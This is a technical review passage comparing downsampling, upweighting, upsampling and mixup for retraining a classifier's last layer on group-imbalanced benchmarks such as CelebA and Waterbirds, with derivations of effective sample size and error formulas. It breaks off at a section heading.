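Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that downsampling helps for distributions of the Gumbel type, which include the Gaussian and the exponential, if the two sample sizes differ enough for their extremes to differ clearly. They find no such benefit for the Weibull type, which has a hard upper limit. With uniform data, the full dataset even gives the better boundary in a fixed fraction of cases. They don't study the Fréchet type, such as the Pareto distribution, where extreme values are much more common. In their abstract, they describe the result as one about "heavy tails", although the Gaussian has light tails in the standard terminology.

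When the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. In the model with four groups, the waterbirds form two clouds, one for each background, with centres $\lVert\Delta_C\rVert$ apart. The cloud for waterbirds on water is wider because it has more examples. If its radius is larger by at least $\lVert\Delta_C\rVert$, it covers the cloud for waterbirds on land. The same happens with the landbirds. The minority examples then play no part in determining the boundary, and the head relies on the background as much as if the minority groups were missing. Downsampling makes the clouds equally wide, so the minority examples help determine the boundary again.

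This condition is demanding, because with 10,000 and 100 Gaussian examples the expected extremes differ by only 1.34 standard deviations. The theorem would therefore cover only backgrounds that shift the features by about that much or less. It would not cover the earlier worked example, where the shift was 3 standard deviations, though the head might still tilt partway in such cases. The theorem also assumes that the classes move further apart as the data grow, since Gaussian classes would otherwise eventually stop being separable.

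Chaudhuri and colleagues checked their explanation on the real benchmarks. On CelebA, WGA was 36% for ERM and 83% after refitting the head on downsampled data. Reducing the 2,048 features to the four combinations that carried about 99% of the variance gave almost the same results, 40% and 83%. The main features of Waterbirds also had visible tails and did not look uniform. These findings fit the theory, but they compare downsampling with an unweighted head, and upweighting should also improve on that.

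### Collapse during long training

In more recent experiments that include upweighting itself, LaBonte and colleagues trained whole networks with balanced classes and without early stopping, for about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA. On CelebA and CivilComments, WGA with upweighting or upsampling collapsed during training until it was no better than with no balancing. Downsampling avoided this collapse and gave the highest WGA on CelebA, 74.1%.

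They think the networks overfitted to the minority group within the smaller class, such as blond men, whose examples have large weights or appear very often in training. That explanation is compatible with the separability argument, because a network that has memorized every blond man in its training data has almost no loss on those examples for the weights to multiply.

Downsampling by class had its own failure on Waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1 in the training data, so balancing the classes cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. Downsampling by group avoids this because it makes all the groups the same size.

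LaBonte and colleagues got the best results on two benchmarks by discarding part of the larger class, then upsampling to correct the remaining imbalance. This gave 81.1% on Waterbirds, where they discarded data until the class ratio was 2:1, and 77.6% on CivilComments, where they stopped at 3:1. Both figures were higher than with any single method, so some of the data that full downsampling discards was evidently useful.

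Hill and colleagues repeated the experiment with balanced groups. Upweighting again led to a collapse on CelebA and CivilComments, and this time also on MultiNLI, with a mild decline on Waterbirds. Downsampling by group held up on all four datasets.

In the comparison most relevant to last-layer retraining, they also refitted heads on group-balanced data using each of the three methods, with three random seeds. On CelebA, downsampling consistently gave a higher WGA than upsampling or upweighting, regardless of how they had balanced the classes when training the original network. They fitted these heads by SGD with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and no explicit regularization.

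### How much of this applies to a retrained head

The separability argument requires separable data, no penalty and very long training. Retraining the last layer often fails to meet any of these conditions.

Whether the data are separable depends mostly on the number of examples. A linear head with 2,048 features can separate up to 2,049 examples, whatever their labels, if the examples are affinely independent. Waterbirds' full validation split has 1,199 examples, so it is almost certainly separable, but it needs little balancing.

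An ERM network gets about 5% of new CelebA photographs wrong, so a linear head probably can't classify all 19,867 examples in CelebA's split correctly. The text benchmarks are even less likely to be separable, because they have more examples and only 768 features from BERT-Base, the language network that most of these papers use. When the data aren't separable, the logistic loss normally has a minimum at a finite $R$, and the position of that minimum depends on the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* likewise finds that the weights help determine the head's constant term in this case.

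A penalty that increases the loss as $R$ grows has a similar effect, because the head stops growing and the weights keep some of their influence. Byrd and Lipton saw this with L2 regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the parameters. They did not see it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and does not limit $R$. DFR's L1 penalty also limits $R$, and Stromberg and colleagues used the same penalty in the comparisons where downsampling and upweighting nearly tied.

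Even without a penalty, a head may never get close to the maximum-margin classifier. Hill and colleagues trained unpenalized heads for ten times the usual number of steps, and the heads still had not converged to it. The theoretical worst-case convergence rate is $\log\log t/\log t$ after $t$ steps, which only halves between ten thousand steps and a trillion. A group's smallest margin also predicted its accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

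This makes it hard to attribute Hill and colleagues' own result on CelebA to separability. A likelier cause is SGD, because a few examples with very large weights produce occasional large steps in a run of small ones. An, Ying and Zhu describe this kind of instability, and a solver that finds the exact minimum avoids it. In Hill and colleagues' experiments with balanced classes, an upweighted head on features from a downsampled network did better on CelebA than any of the networks without a refitted head, which is also evidence against a general weakness in upweighting.

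Downsampling also needs regularization. It leaves 728 photographs in CelebA and 532 in Waterbirds, few enough that a head with 2,048 features can separate them. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the L1 penalty, worst-group accuracy fell by 2.3 points on CelebA and 5.2 on Waterbirds.

Byrd and Lipton raise one objection to upweighting that a penalty does not remove. On separable data, the strength of the penalty determines how much the weights matter, so adjusting $\lambda$ to prevent overfitting also changes how strongly the head favours the small groups. Downsampling keeps the groups equal in size whatever the value of $\lambda$. This is an advantage when the retraining set is badly imbalanced and has fewer examples than features, but none of the four standard validation splits meets both conditions.

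## The case for upweighting

Upweighting aims at the same balanced classifier as downsampling, but it uses every example in the retraining set and involves no random draw. For these reasons, Stromberg and colleagues question why downsampling is so much more common. When they retrained last layers with both methods, worst-group accuracy was about the same, and the upweighted results barely changed from run to run. They say downsampling likely varies more because it shrinks the dataset and randomly chooses which majority examples to keep, but they did not test the two causes separately.

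### Results on five benchmarks

Stromberg and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for each image benchmark and a BERT model for each text benchmark, then froze the networks. They refitted the head on half of the validation split using L1-penalized logistic regression, and used the other half to choose among 20 penalty strengths. For each method, they repeated this search ten times, fixed the strength chosen most often, and ran the method with ten random seeds. They fitted each downsampled head to a single draw of the data and did not average over draws as DFR does.

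These are the mean worst-group accuracies with correct group labels, from the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The ± figures are standard deviations over runs on the same retraining set.

| Benchmark | No balancing | Downsampling | Upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44.28 ± 0.5% | 86.05 ± 0.84% | 86.11 ± 0% |
| CMNIST | 91.81 ± 0.08% | 95.73 ± 0.58% | 95.19 ± 0% |
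| Waterbirds | 87.35 ± 0.06% | 92.14 ± 0.99% | 90.92 ± 0.07% |
| MultiNLI | 65.36 ± 0.35% | 73.19 ± 1.16% | 74.31 ± 0.07% |
| CivilComments | 58.59 ± 0.01% | 80.66 ± 0.21% | 81.08 ± 0.01% |

Upweighting is ahead on three benchmarks and behind on two, and the average difference is only 0.03 points. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy of 86.11% means it correctly classified 155 of the 180 blond men in the test split. The downsampled heads correctly classified about 0.1 fewer on average.

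Differences of half a point probably mean little here. The backgrounds in the Waterbirds retraining set are already balanced, so weighting by class gives almost the same weights as weighting by group, yet class weighting scored 91.40% and group weighting 90.92%.

The two methods also performed similarly when Stromberg and colleagues balanced only the classes. The largest gap was on CelebA, where downsampling reached 74.50% and upweighting reached 73.89%. MultiNLI was the only benchmark where class downsampling varied less than class upweighting (0.07 against 0.15 points). Its classes are already almost equal in size, so downsampling by class discards very little data.

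### Results with noisy group labels

In the runs with flipped attribute labels, Stromberg and colleagues drew a new random set of flips for each seed. The flips change the weights, so upweighted results now vary between seeds too.

| Labels flipped | Method | CelebA | CMNIST | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Downsampling | 84.05 ± 1.83% | 94.77 ± 0.46% | 91.73 ± 0.44% | 67.96 ± 1.14% | 80.42 ± 0.24% |
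| | Upweighting | 82.55 ± 0.67% | 94.60 ± 0.22% | 90.98 ± 0.13% | 69.21 ± 0.46% | 80.96 ± 0.02% |
| 10% | Downsampling | 83.00 ± 1.17% | 94.26 ± 0.33% | 92.07 ± 0.27% | 65.94 ± 0.39% | 81.14 ± 0.09% |
| | Upweighting | 82.39 ± 0.43% | 94.03 ± 0.22% | 90.95 ± 0.15% | 66.22 ± 0.24% | 80.87 ± 0.01% |
| 15% | Downsampling | 81.67 ± 1.89% | 93.90 ± 0.58% | 92.19 ± 0.73% | 64.93 ± 0.24% | 81.07 ± 0.15% |
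| | Upweighting | 81.72 ± 0.52% | 93.54 ± 0.31% | 90.86 ± 0.16% | 65.26 ± 0.24% | 80.78 ± 0.03% |
| 20% | Downsampling | 78.83 ± 1.98% | 93.15 ± 0.41% | 92.44 ± 0.65% | 65.31 ± 0.13% | 81.25 ± 0.17% |
| | Upweighting | 78.72 ± 0.96% | 93.12 ± 0.28% | 90.89 ± 0.25% | 65.87 ± 0.19% | 80.73 ± 0.02% |

Downsampling varied more in 18 of these 20 comparisons. Both exceptions are on MultiNLI, where the methods tied at 15% noise and downsampling varied less at 20%.

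Wrong labels make the smallest group look bigger, which may explain the exceptions. With 20% of MultiNLI's labels flipped, downsampling keeps about 17,600 sentence pairs instead of 1,800. At that noise level, neither method does much better than no balancing, so the random draw also has less effect on the results. On CelebA, the downsampled set grows only from about 360 photographs to 1,440, and the results varied more than with correct labels.

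Downsampling led on Waterbirds at every noise level, by 0.8 to 1.6 points, and upweighting led on MultiNLI at every level. Each method may therefore have a small real advantage on one benchmark. But all the runs share the same features and test examples, so the repeated leads are not independent evidence.

### An earlier comparison and mixup

Welfert and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of Stromberg and colleagues, had already compared the two methods on three image benchmarks. They also used logistic regression with a strong L1 penalty. They report worst-group error, so lower is better, and each figure is a mean over ten runs:

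| Benchmark | No balancing | Downsampling | Upweighting | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 56.7 ± 0.0% | 19.3 ± 3.1% | 21.7 ± 0.0% | 22.9 ± 1.5% |
| CMNIST | 9.1 ± 0.0% | 7.0 ± 0.4% | 5.4 ± 0.0% | 6.2 ± 0.4% |
| Waterbirds | 14.5 ± 0.0% | 9.9 ± 0.8% | 10.0 ± 0.0% | 10.0 ± 0.7% |

Downsampling did better on CelebA by 2.4 points, or about four of the 180 blond men. That is less than one standard deviation of the downsampled runs. Upweighting did better on CMNIST by 1.6 points, which is four standard deviations. In the later paper, however, downsampling was half a point ahead on CMNIST.

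Mixup balances the data by blending examples. It takes two examples from the same class with different attributes, such as a blond woman and a blond man, and averages their features:

$$x=\Lambda x_1+(1-\Lambda)x_2.$$

The mixing proportion $\Lambda$ is drawn from a symmetric distribution between 0 and 1, so a blend may be mostly the woman or mostly the man, but each contributes half on average. On Waterbirds, the average blended landbird and the average blended waterbird therefore have the same half-land, half-water background, and the background no longer helps to distinguish the classes. Welfert and colleagues prove that mixup has the same worst-group error as the other two methods in the Gaussian model with four groups.

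As they define it, mixup doesn't change the class proportions. This doesn't matter in their model, where the classes are equal in size, but non-blond people outnumber blond people by about 5.5 to 1 in CelebA's validation split. Mixup also chooses pairs and mixing proportions at random, so its results vary between runs even though it doesn't shrink the dataset.

A different team compared downsampling with upsampling, which also keeps all the data. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, report these WGAs over three runs:

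| Benchmark | Downsampling | Upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 88.1 ± 1.0% | 87.0 ± 1.1% |
| Waterbirds | 91.6 ± 1.9% | 92.4 ± 0.9% |
| CivilComments | 79.2 ± 1.8% | 81.8 ± 1.6% |
| MultiNLI | 68.3 ± 1.8% | 70.8 ± 0.8% |

Upsampling had higher worst-group accuracy than downsampling on three of the four benchmarks, by about 2.5 points on each text benchmark. Downsampling's accuracy also varied more across runs on those three, although a standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate.

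Keeping the data also has theoretical support. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg and colleagues derive the error of each method for two Gaussian classes when data are limited. Their formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% for upweighting and 9.1% for downsampling when the smaller class has 20% of the data, there are five examples per feature, and the class means are four standard deviations apart. With unlimited data, both would reach 2.3%.

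The 5.5% figure requires the best possible weight, which is larger than the usual choice, the inverse of the class's share. The formulas also assume squared error and no penalty. An L1 penalty reduces the number of features in use, which may be why the benchmarks show no comparable advantage for upweighting.

### Upweighting without group labels

Stromberg and colleagues also use upweighting in a method that needs no group labels for the retraining set. They call it RAD-UW, short for regularized annotation of domains with upweighting. It fits two heads:

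1. The first head trains on the imbalanced data with a very strong L1 penalty, which leaves it only a few features. These should mostly be the spurious ones, because the spurious correlation holds for most of the data. RAD-UW marks every example that this head misclassifies as a minority example.
2. The second head trains on all the data with a separate L1 penalty. The marked examples have weight $c$ in the loss and the others have weight 1.

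The two penalties and $c$ all need tuning. For CelebA, Stromberg and colleagues tried five values of $c$ from 20 to 40. They chose the settings on a held-out set with correct group labels, so the method still needs some group labels.

Replacing the first head's L1 penalty with L2 lowered WGA from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments. This fits the idea that the first head should rely on a few spurious features, since L2 shrinks weights without setting many to zero.

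Comparing RAD-UW with class weighting roughly shows how much group information the first head captures. RAD-UW was almost ten points better on CelebA (83.5% against 73.9%), but the two methods were about equal on CivilComments (81.6% against 81.5%), so guessing the groups there gave almost no benefit over using the class labels alone.

Correct group labels still help on some benchmarks. Upweighting with them beat RAD-UW by 2.6 points on CelebA and 5.8 on MultiNLI. RAD-UW overtook both label-based methods on those two benchmarks once 10% of the labels were wrong, and on CMNIST at 15%. It was ahead on Waterbirds and CivilComments even when the labels were correct.

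### Does SELF vary more?

The competing method in these experiments is LaBonte and colleagues' selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). It selects a small number of held-out examples, usually 20, 100 or 500, and finetunes the existing last layer on them instead of fitting a new one, sampling each class equally often. The misclassification version selects the examples with the highest loss. Other versions select the examples on which the trained network's predictions differ most from those of a regularized version of the network, such as an earlier checkpoint. These versions need class labels only for the selected examples.

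Stromberg and colleagues write that the misclassification version "consistently has higher variance than RAD-UW", and think its class balancing is the likely reason. They tabulate both their own runs of SELF and the original results:

| Benchmark | RAD-UW | SELF, their runs | SELF, original results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.51 ± 0.02% | 83.48 ± 0.02% | 83.0 ± 6.1% |
| CMNIST | 94.06 ± 0.15% | 92.04 ± 0.20% | |
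| Waterbirds | 92.52 ± 0% | 92.83 ± 0.49% | 92.6 ± 0.8% |
| MultiNLI | 68.53 ± 0.14% | 64.02 ± 0% | 72.2 ± 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 81.57 ± 0.03% | 60.61 ± 0.04% | 62.7 ± 4.6% |

Their own runs, which use the same features for both methods, don't support the word "consistently". SELF varied clearly more on Waterbirds, less on MultiNLI, and about the same on the other three benchmarks. The large standard deviations all come from the original paper, which probably trained a new network for each of its three runs. That would increase the variance whichever method refitted the head.

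The CelebA figures for RAD-UW and SELF are also odd. Each photograph of a blond man changes that group's accuracy by 0.56 points, so the group can't have a mean of 83.51% with a standard deviation of 0.02 points. Either a larger group had the lowest accuracy in these runs, or the standard deviations were reported as fractions, in which case 0.02 means about two points.

Class balancing probably doesn't explain the original results either. All versions of SELF balance the classes, but on CelebA the two disagreement versions had standard deviations of only 1.6 and 0.9 points, compared with 6.1 for the misclassification version. How the examples are selected seems to matter more. LaBonte and colleagues found that after finetuning, the misclassification version still got most of its selected CelebA examples wrong, averaging 25% accuracy with a standard deviation of 22 points.

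SELF did vary more in a separate test, where Stromberg and colleagues trained the original network on data with 20% label noise. On CelebA, WGA was 80.55 ± 0.02% for RAD-UW and 31.86 ± 2.32% for SELF. On Waterbirds, it was 86.12 ± 0.05% for RAD-UW and 67.43 ± 4.48% for SELF. SELF starts from the network's existing head, which the noise had damaged, while RAD-UW fits a new one. The result is a good reason to prefer RAD-UW when the original labels are unreliable, but it provides little evidence about the effect of upweighting itself, because the methods differ in many other ways.

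### Why the CelebA results conflict

Upweighting tied with downsampling on CelebA for Stromberg and colleagues but clearly lost in the experiments by Hill and colleagues. Other comparisons on CelebA also disagree:

| Comparison | Alternative to downsampling | Fitting of the head | WGA, downsampling | WGA, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stromberg and colleagues | Upweighting | Logistic regression solver, tuned L1 penalty | 86.1% | 86.1% |
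| Welfert and colleagues | Upweighting | Logistic regression, strong L1 penalty | 80.7% | 78.3% |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Upsampling | SGD, weak L2 penalty, falling learning rate | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Upsampling | Solver with L1 and averaging for downsampling, SGD for upsampling | 88.3% | 67.7% |
| Hill and colleagues | Upweighting and upsampling | SGD, no penalty, fixed learning rate | Higher | Lower |

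The uneven steps that SGD takes with large weights are an obvious possible explanation. With batches of 32, the size Hill and colleagues used for training whole networks, about three batches in four would contain no blond man. When one does appear, his photograph's weight of 47 exceeds the combined weight of the other 31, which is about 40. But upsampling, which uses no large weights, also lost in the same experiments, so uneven steps can't be the whole explanation.

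Overfitting could affect both methods. Hill and colleagues trained each CelebA head for 20 epochs without a penalty. If an epoch means one pass through the balanced data, the downsampled head trained for only about 230 steps, while the other two trained for about 6,200. Upsampling would then show the head each of the roughly 91 blond men more than 500 times, while downsampling would show each one 20 times. Downsampling may have done better partly because its training ended much earlier.

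The near tie in the upsampling experiment by LaBonte and colleagues complicates this explanation, because their upsampled heads also took about 25 times as many steps as their downsampled ones. Their L2 penalty was so weak that it would have shrunk the weights by no more than a percent or two over the whole run. Their learning rate seems more likely to have made the difference, since it started at less than a third of Hill and colleagues' rate and then fell towards zero.

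Stromberg and colleagues also tuned a penalty separately for each method, whereas Hill and colleagues used one learning rate and no penalty throughout. A single setting can suit one method better than another, and a penalty tuned for upweighting might have prevented the overfitting.

The features were also different. Stromberg and colleagues trained their CelebA network for 50 epochs with a fixed learning rate, while Hill and colleagues trained theirs for 20 epochs with a different optimizer, AdamW, and a falling learning rate. Hill and colleagues found that downsampling did better however they balanced the classes during this training, so class balancing is unlikely to explain the different results, but the other differences could. Upweighting scored almost eight points lower for Welfert and colleagues than for Stromberg and colleagues, even though both used L1-penalized logistic regression.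 Features and tuning evidently can matter more than the choice between downsampling and upweighting.

The weights may have been too small, as the theory in *Thumb on the Scale* suggests for limited data. This alone would not explain the conflict, because Stromberg and colleagues used ordinary inverse-share weights and still found that upweighting tied with downsampling.

These explanations are all untested, because none of the five comparisons holds the features fixed and changes only the solver, the penalty or the amount of tuning. The experiment would take little compute, since it only requires saving one set of CelebA features and fitting upweighted and downsampled heads to them with each solver, with and without a penalty.

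## How much information downsampling discards

Downsampling CelebA's validation split discards 96% of the photographs but a much smaller share of the useful information, because most of the discarded photographs come from groups that the head already had plenty of examples of. Stromberg and colleagues list the smaller dataset first among the likely reasons that downsampled results vary more. Survey statistics has a standard way to calculate the effect of the lost data.

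### Effective sample size

Survey researchers often end up with too many respondents of one kind and too few of another, and use weights to correct this. Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can move it a lot. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed an approximation for the resulting increase in variance, which Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, gives as one plus the relative variance of the weights (their variance divided by the square of their mean). Dividing the number of examples by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

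$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\text{relative variance}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. If all the weights are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}=n$. If one example has nearly all the weight, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to 1.

Upweighting gives each example in group $g$ a weight of $n/(Gn_g)$. There are $n_g$ such examples, so each group's weights add up to $n/G$ and the total is $n$. The squared weights add up to

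$$\sum_{g=1}^{G} n_g\left(\frac{n}{Gn_g}\right)^2=\frac{n^2}{G^2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_g}.$$

Dividing $n^2$ by this sum gives

$$n_{\text{up}}=\frac{G^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g}=G\times\frac{G}{\sum_g 1/n_g}.$$

The last fraction is the harmonic mean of the group sizes, an average that depends mostly on the smallest values. Downsampling keeps $n_{\min}$ examples from each group with equal weights, so its effective sample size is just the number of examples it keeps, $n_{\text{down}}=G\,n_{\min}$. The ratio of the two is

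$$\frac{n_{\text{up}}}{n_{\text{down}}}=\frac{G}{\sum_g n_{\min}/n_g}.$$

Each term in the sum is at most 1, and the smallest group's term is exactly 1. The sum is therefore between 1 and $G$, and so is the ratio. The ratio equals 1 when all groups are the same size and approaches $G$ when one group is much smaller than all the others. If two groups tie for smallest, it can't exceed $G/2$.

For example, suppose one group has 100 examples and another has 10. Upweighting the smaller group uses all 110, which is equivalent to having about 36 equally weighted examples. Downsampling the larger group leaves 20.

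### What the benchmarks lose

For CelebA's validation split, the formula gives

$$n_{\text{up}}=\frac{16}{\frac{1}{8535}+\frac{1}{8276}+\frac{1}{2874}+\frac{1}{182}}\approx2{,}631,$$

compared with 728 for downsampling. Downsampling therefore loses a factor of about 3.6 in information, even though it keeps only one photograph in 27. The standard error, which depends on the square root of the sample size, is about 1.9 times as large.

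The 182 photographs of blond men limit both methods. They account for 90% of the sum in the denominator, so upweighting could not exceed an effective size of $16\times182=2{,}912$, however many photographs the other groups had. Doubling the other three groups would add 19,685 photographs but raise the effective size by only 5%, whereas adding 182 more photographs of blond men would raise it by 82%.

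This also means we can avoid most of the loss without keeping all the data. If we kept ten photographs from each larger group for every blond man and weighted the groups to balance them, we would use 5,642 photographs, or 28% of the split. The effective size would be 2,240, which is 85% of what full upweighting achieves.

The same calculation for all five benchmarks gives:

| Benchmark | Examples | Kept by downsampling | Discarded | Effective size with upweighting | Ratio |
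|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 19,867 | 728 | 96% | 2,631 | 3.6 |
| MultiNLI | 82,462 | 3,678 | 96% | 11,179 | 3.0 |
| CivilComments | 45,180 | 8,444 | 81% | 17,392 | 2.1 |
| CMNIST | 15,000 | 2,940 | 80% | 5,342 | 1.8 |
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 532 | 56% | 828 | 1.6 |

The share of data discarded is a poor guide to how much information downsampling loses. Downsampling discards 96% of both CelebA and MultiNLI but loses less information on MultiNLI, even though MultiNLI's six groups would allow a ratio of up to 6. This is because MultiNLI has two very small groups, with 613 and 797 examples, so two groups limit upweighting instead of one. In both Waterbirds and CMNIST, the two smallest groups are almost the same size, which keeps the ratios below 2.

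The Waterbirds row uses the group sizes from Hill and colleagues, which also appear in *SAGE* (2026), a paper on generative methods for the same problem. Stromberg and colleagues list slightly different sizes, with 137 images in the smallest group. Those sizes give 548 for downsampling and about 848 for upweighting, which is almost the same ratio.

The ratios don't predict which method will do better. In experiments by Stromberg and colleagues, upweighting did better on exactly the three benchmarks with the highest ratios, but this would happen by chance one time in ten. When LaBonte and colleagues compared downsampling with upsampling, downsampling did better only on CelebA, which has the highest ratio.

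### If some groups are noisier than others

Kish's approximation assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being measured, which is false here because the groups differ in ways that matter to the classifier. *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* (Little and Vartivarian, 2005) shows that weighting can even reduce the variance of a survey estimate when the groups have different averages.

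Fortunately, comparing upweighting with downsampling requires a weaker assumption. Both methods give every group a share of exactly $1/G$, so differences between the group averages add no variance to either. Only the variation within each group matters. If every group has the same internal variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a balanced average is

$$\text{Var}_{\text{up}}=\frac{\sigma^2}{G^2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_g},\qquad \text{Var}_{\text{down}}=\frac{\sigma^2}{G\,n_{\min}}.$$

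These are $\sigma^2$ divided by the two effective sample sizes, so the ratio is correct as long as the examples in all groups are equally noisy.

The same reasoning applies to heads as well as averages. A head is fitted when the weighted gradients of the examples' losses cancel out. Random error in the average gradient moves the head away from its target, by a distance roughly proportional to the error if there are many more examples than features. Both methods have the same expected loss, so the constant of proportionality is the same for both.

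The noise is probably not exactly equal across groups. An example pulls hardest when the head misclassifies it, and even a balanced head misclassifies blond men more often than the other groups. If the variance of the pulls were four times as large for blond men as for everyone else, the ratio on CelebA would fall from 3.6 to 1.7, because the noise from blond men would dominate both methods. If it were a quarter as large, the ratio would rise to 9.1, above the usual limit of $G$. Blond men are probably the noisier group, so 3.6 is more likely to overstate the loss than understate it.

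### Reading the convergence rates

Welfert and colleagues derive how quickly each method's head approaches the one it would learn from unlimited data. With $p$ features, the squared distance to that ideal head shrinks at a rate of $p/n$ for upweighting and $p/n_{\min}$ for downsampling.

These rates make downsampling look much worse than it is, because they leave out constant factors, and the factor missing from $p/n$ grows as the minority groups shrink. In the accompanying simulation, each minority group has a share of 1/64, so $n_{\min}$ is about $n/64$. The rates alone would therefore put the squared distance for downsampling 64 times as high as for upweighting.

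Effective sample sizes give an estimate of the missing factor. In the simulation's model of four Gaussian groups, where each minority group has a share of $\pi_0$, the formulas become

$$n_{\text{up}}=8\pi_0(1-2\pi_0)\,n,\qquad n_{\text{down}}=4\pi_0\,n.$$

If the squared distance is roughly proportional to $p/n_{\text{eff}}$, then relative to a balanced dataset of the same size it is:

| Share of each minority group | Upweighting | Downsampling | Ratio |
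|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 6.5 | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| 1/64 | 8.3 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 125 | 250 | 2.0 |

As the minority groups shrink, both methods get worse at almost the same rate. Downsampling never does more than twice as badly as upweighting, because the model has two equally small groups. On a dataset like CelebA, with a single very small group, it could do up to four times as badly.

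The simulation fits this reading. The squared error of the fitted weights fell at a similar rate for every method, so Welfert and colleagues suggested that a tighter analysis may be possible. A method that needs about twice as much data would still converge at the same rate, since its error would stay about twice as high at every sample size.

The constants also help explain the rates for the other two methods. ERM has the same $p/n$ rate as upweighting, but it converges faster in practice because it has no uneven weights to reduce its effective sample size. However, the head it converges to relies on the background. Mixup blends examples from the whole dataset, but its rate still contains a $p/n_{\min}$ term because every blend needs one example from a minority group. Reusing those examples in new combinations can't replace collecting more of them.

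### From sample size to error

Effective sample size measures how precisely the data determine the head, but not how often the head is wrong. *Thumb on the Scale*, by Stromberg and colleagues, gives formulas for the error in a simpler model with two classes and no second attribute.

The smaller class has a share of $\pi_+$ and the larger class $\pi_-$. Their features are Gaussian, centred on $\mu$ for the smaller class and $-\mu$ for the larger, with independent noise of variance 1 in every direction. The length of $\mu$ is $s$, so the class means are $2s$ standard deviations apart. The head minimizes squared error without a penalty.

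The most important quantity is $\delta=d/n$, the number of features divided by the number of examples ($d$ is the same as $p$ above). The analysis lets both numbers grow without limit while $\delta$ stays fixed, so overfitting doesn't disappear the way it would if only the number of examples grew.

For upweighting, Stromberg and colleagues use the weight that makes the errors of the two classes equal. The error in both classes is then

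$$\text{Error}=Q\left(\frac{s^2\sqrt{1-\Delta}}{\sqrt{s^2+\Delta}}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\delta}{4\pi_+}+\frac{\delta}{4\pi_-},$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. With unlimited data $\Delta$ is 0 and the error is $Q(s)$, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve in both classes. As $\Delta$ grows, the numerator shrinks and the denominator increases, so the error rises.

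Downsampling needs no new formula. It keeps $2\pi_+n$ examples, which raises the ratio of features to examples from $\delta$ to $\delta/(2\pi_+)$, and it makes the two classes equal in size. Substituting these values gives the same expression with

$$\Delta=\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+}.$$

In both cases, $\Delta$ is the number of features divided by the effective sample size. With two groups, upweighting has an effective size of $4/(1/n_++1/n_-)$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the class sizes. Dividing $d$ by this gives

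$$\frac{d}{4}\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)=\frac{\delta}{4\pi_+}+\frac{\delta}{4\pi_-}.$$

Downsampling keeps $2n_+$ examples, and $d/(2n_+)=\delta/(2\pi_+)$. Stromberg and colleagues' result matches Kish's formula exactly, even though they derived it in a completely different way and their weight isn't quite the inverse share.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples with 100 features, and 100 of the examples belong to the smaller class. Then $\delta=0.1$ and $\pi_+=0.1$. Let $s=2$, so the class means are four standard deviations apart. The effective sample size is 360 for upweighting and 200 for downsampling, a ratio of 1.8.

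For upweighting, $\Delta=100/360\approx0.278$, and the error is

$$Q\left(\frac{4\sqrt{0.722}}{\sqrt{4.278}}\right)\approx Q(1.64)\approx5.0\%.$$

For downsampling, $\Delta=100/200=0.5$, and the error is

$$Q\left(\frac{4\sqrt{0.5}}{\sqrt{4.5}}\right)\approx Q(1.33)\approx9.1\%.$$

With unlimited data, both methods would reach an error of $Q(2)\approx2.3\%$. Limited data therefore raises the error by 2.7 points for upweighting and 6.8 points for downsampling. The increase is 2.5 times as large for downsampling, although the effective sample sizes differ by a factor of only 1.8.

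This is because the error rises faster and faster as $\Delta$ approaches 1. The next table changes only the number of examples:

| Examples | Features per example ($\delta$) | Error, upweighting | Error, downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 667 | 0.15 | 7.3% | 17.9% |

The ratio of effective sample sizes is 1.8 in every row. With 100 examples per feature, that makes almost no difference to the error, but with fewer than seven, the difference is more than ten points. As the dataset shrinks towards 500 examples, downsampling approaches one example per feature and its error approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing, while upweighting's error approaches only 10.6%. A penalty on the head's weights would make downsampling's failure less severe by limiting overfitting.

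### When downsampling makes the data separable

A linear head can usually separate a dataset that has fewer examples than features, and downsampling can push a dataset past this point.

Half of CelebA's validation split, for example, has nearly five photographs for each of the 2,048 features, but downsampling leaves fewer than one photograph for every five features. Downsampling would keep more photographs than features only if the smallest group had more than 512.

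When half of its split goes to retraining, CMNIST also has fewer examples than features after downsampling, which keeps about 1,470 of the 7,500 digits that upweighting uses. For the text benchmarks, half of each split still leaves over 1,800 examples after downsampling, more than the 768 features.

When a downsampled set is separable, it is still balanced, but many heads fit it perfectly. The penalty, or when training stops, determines which of them the method returns. The error formulas don't apply to this case, because the one for downsampling requires $\delta$ to be less than $2\pi_+$, and the equal-error weight for upweighting exists only under the same condition.

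### How many features count

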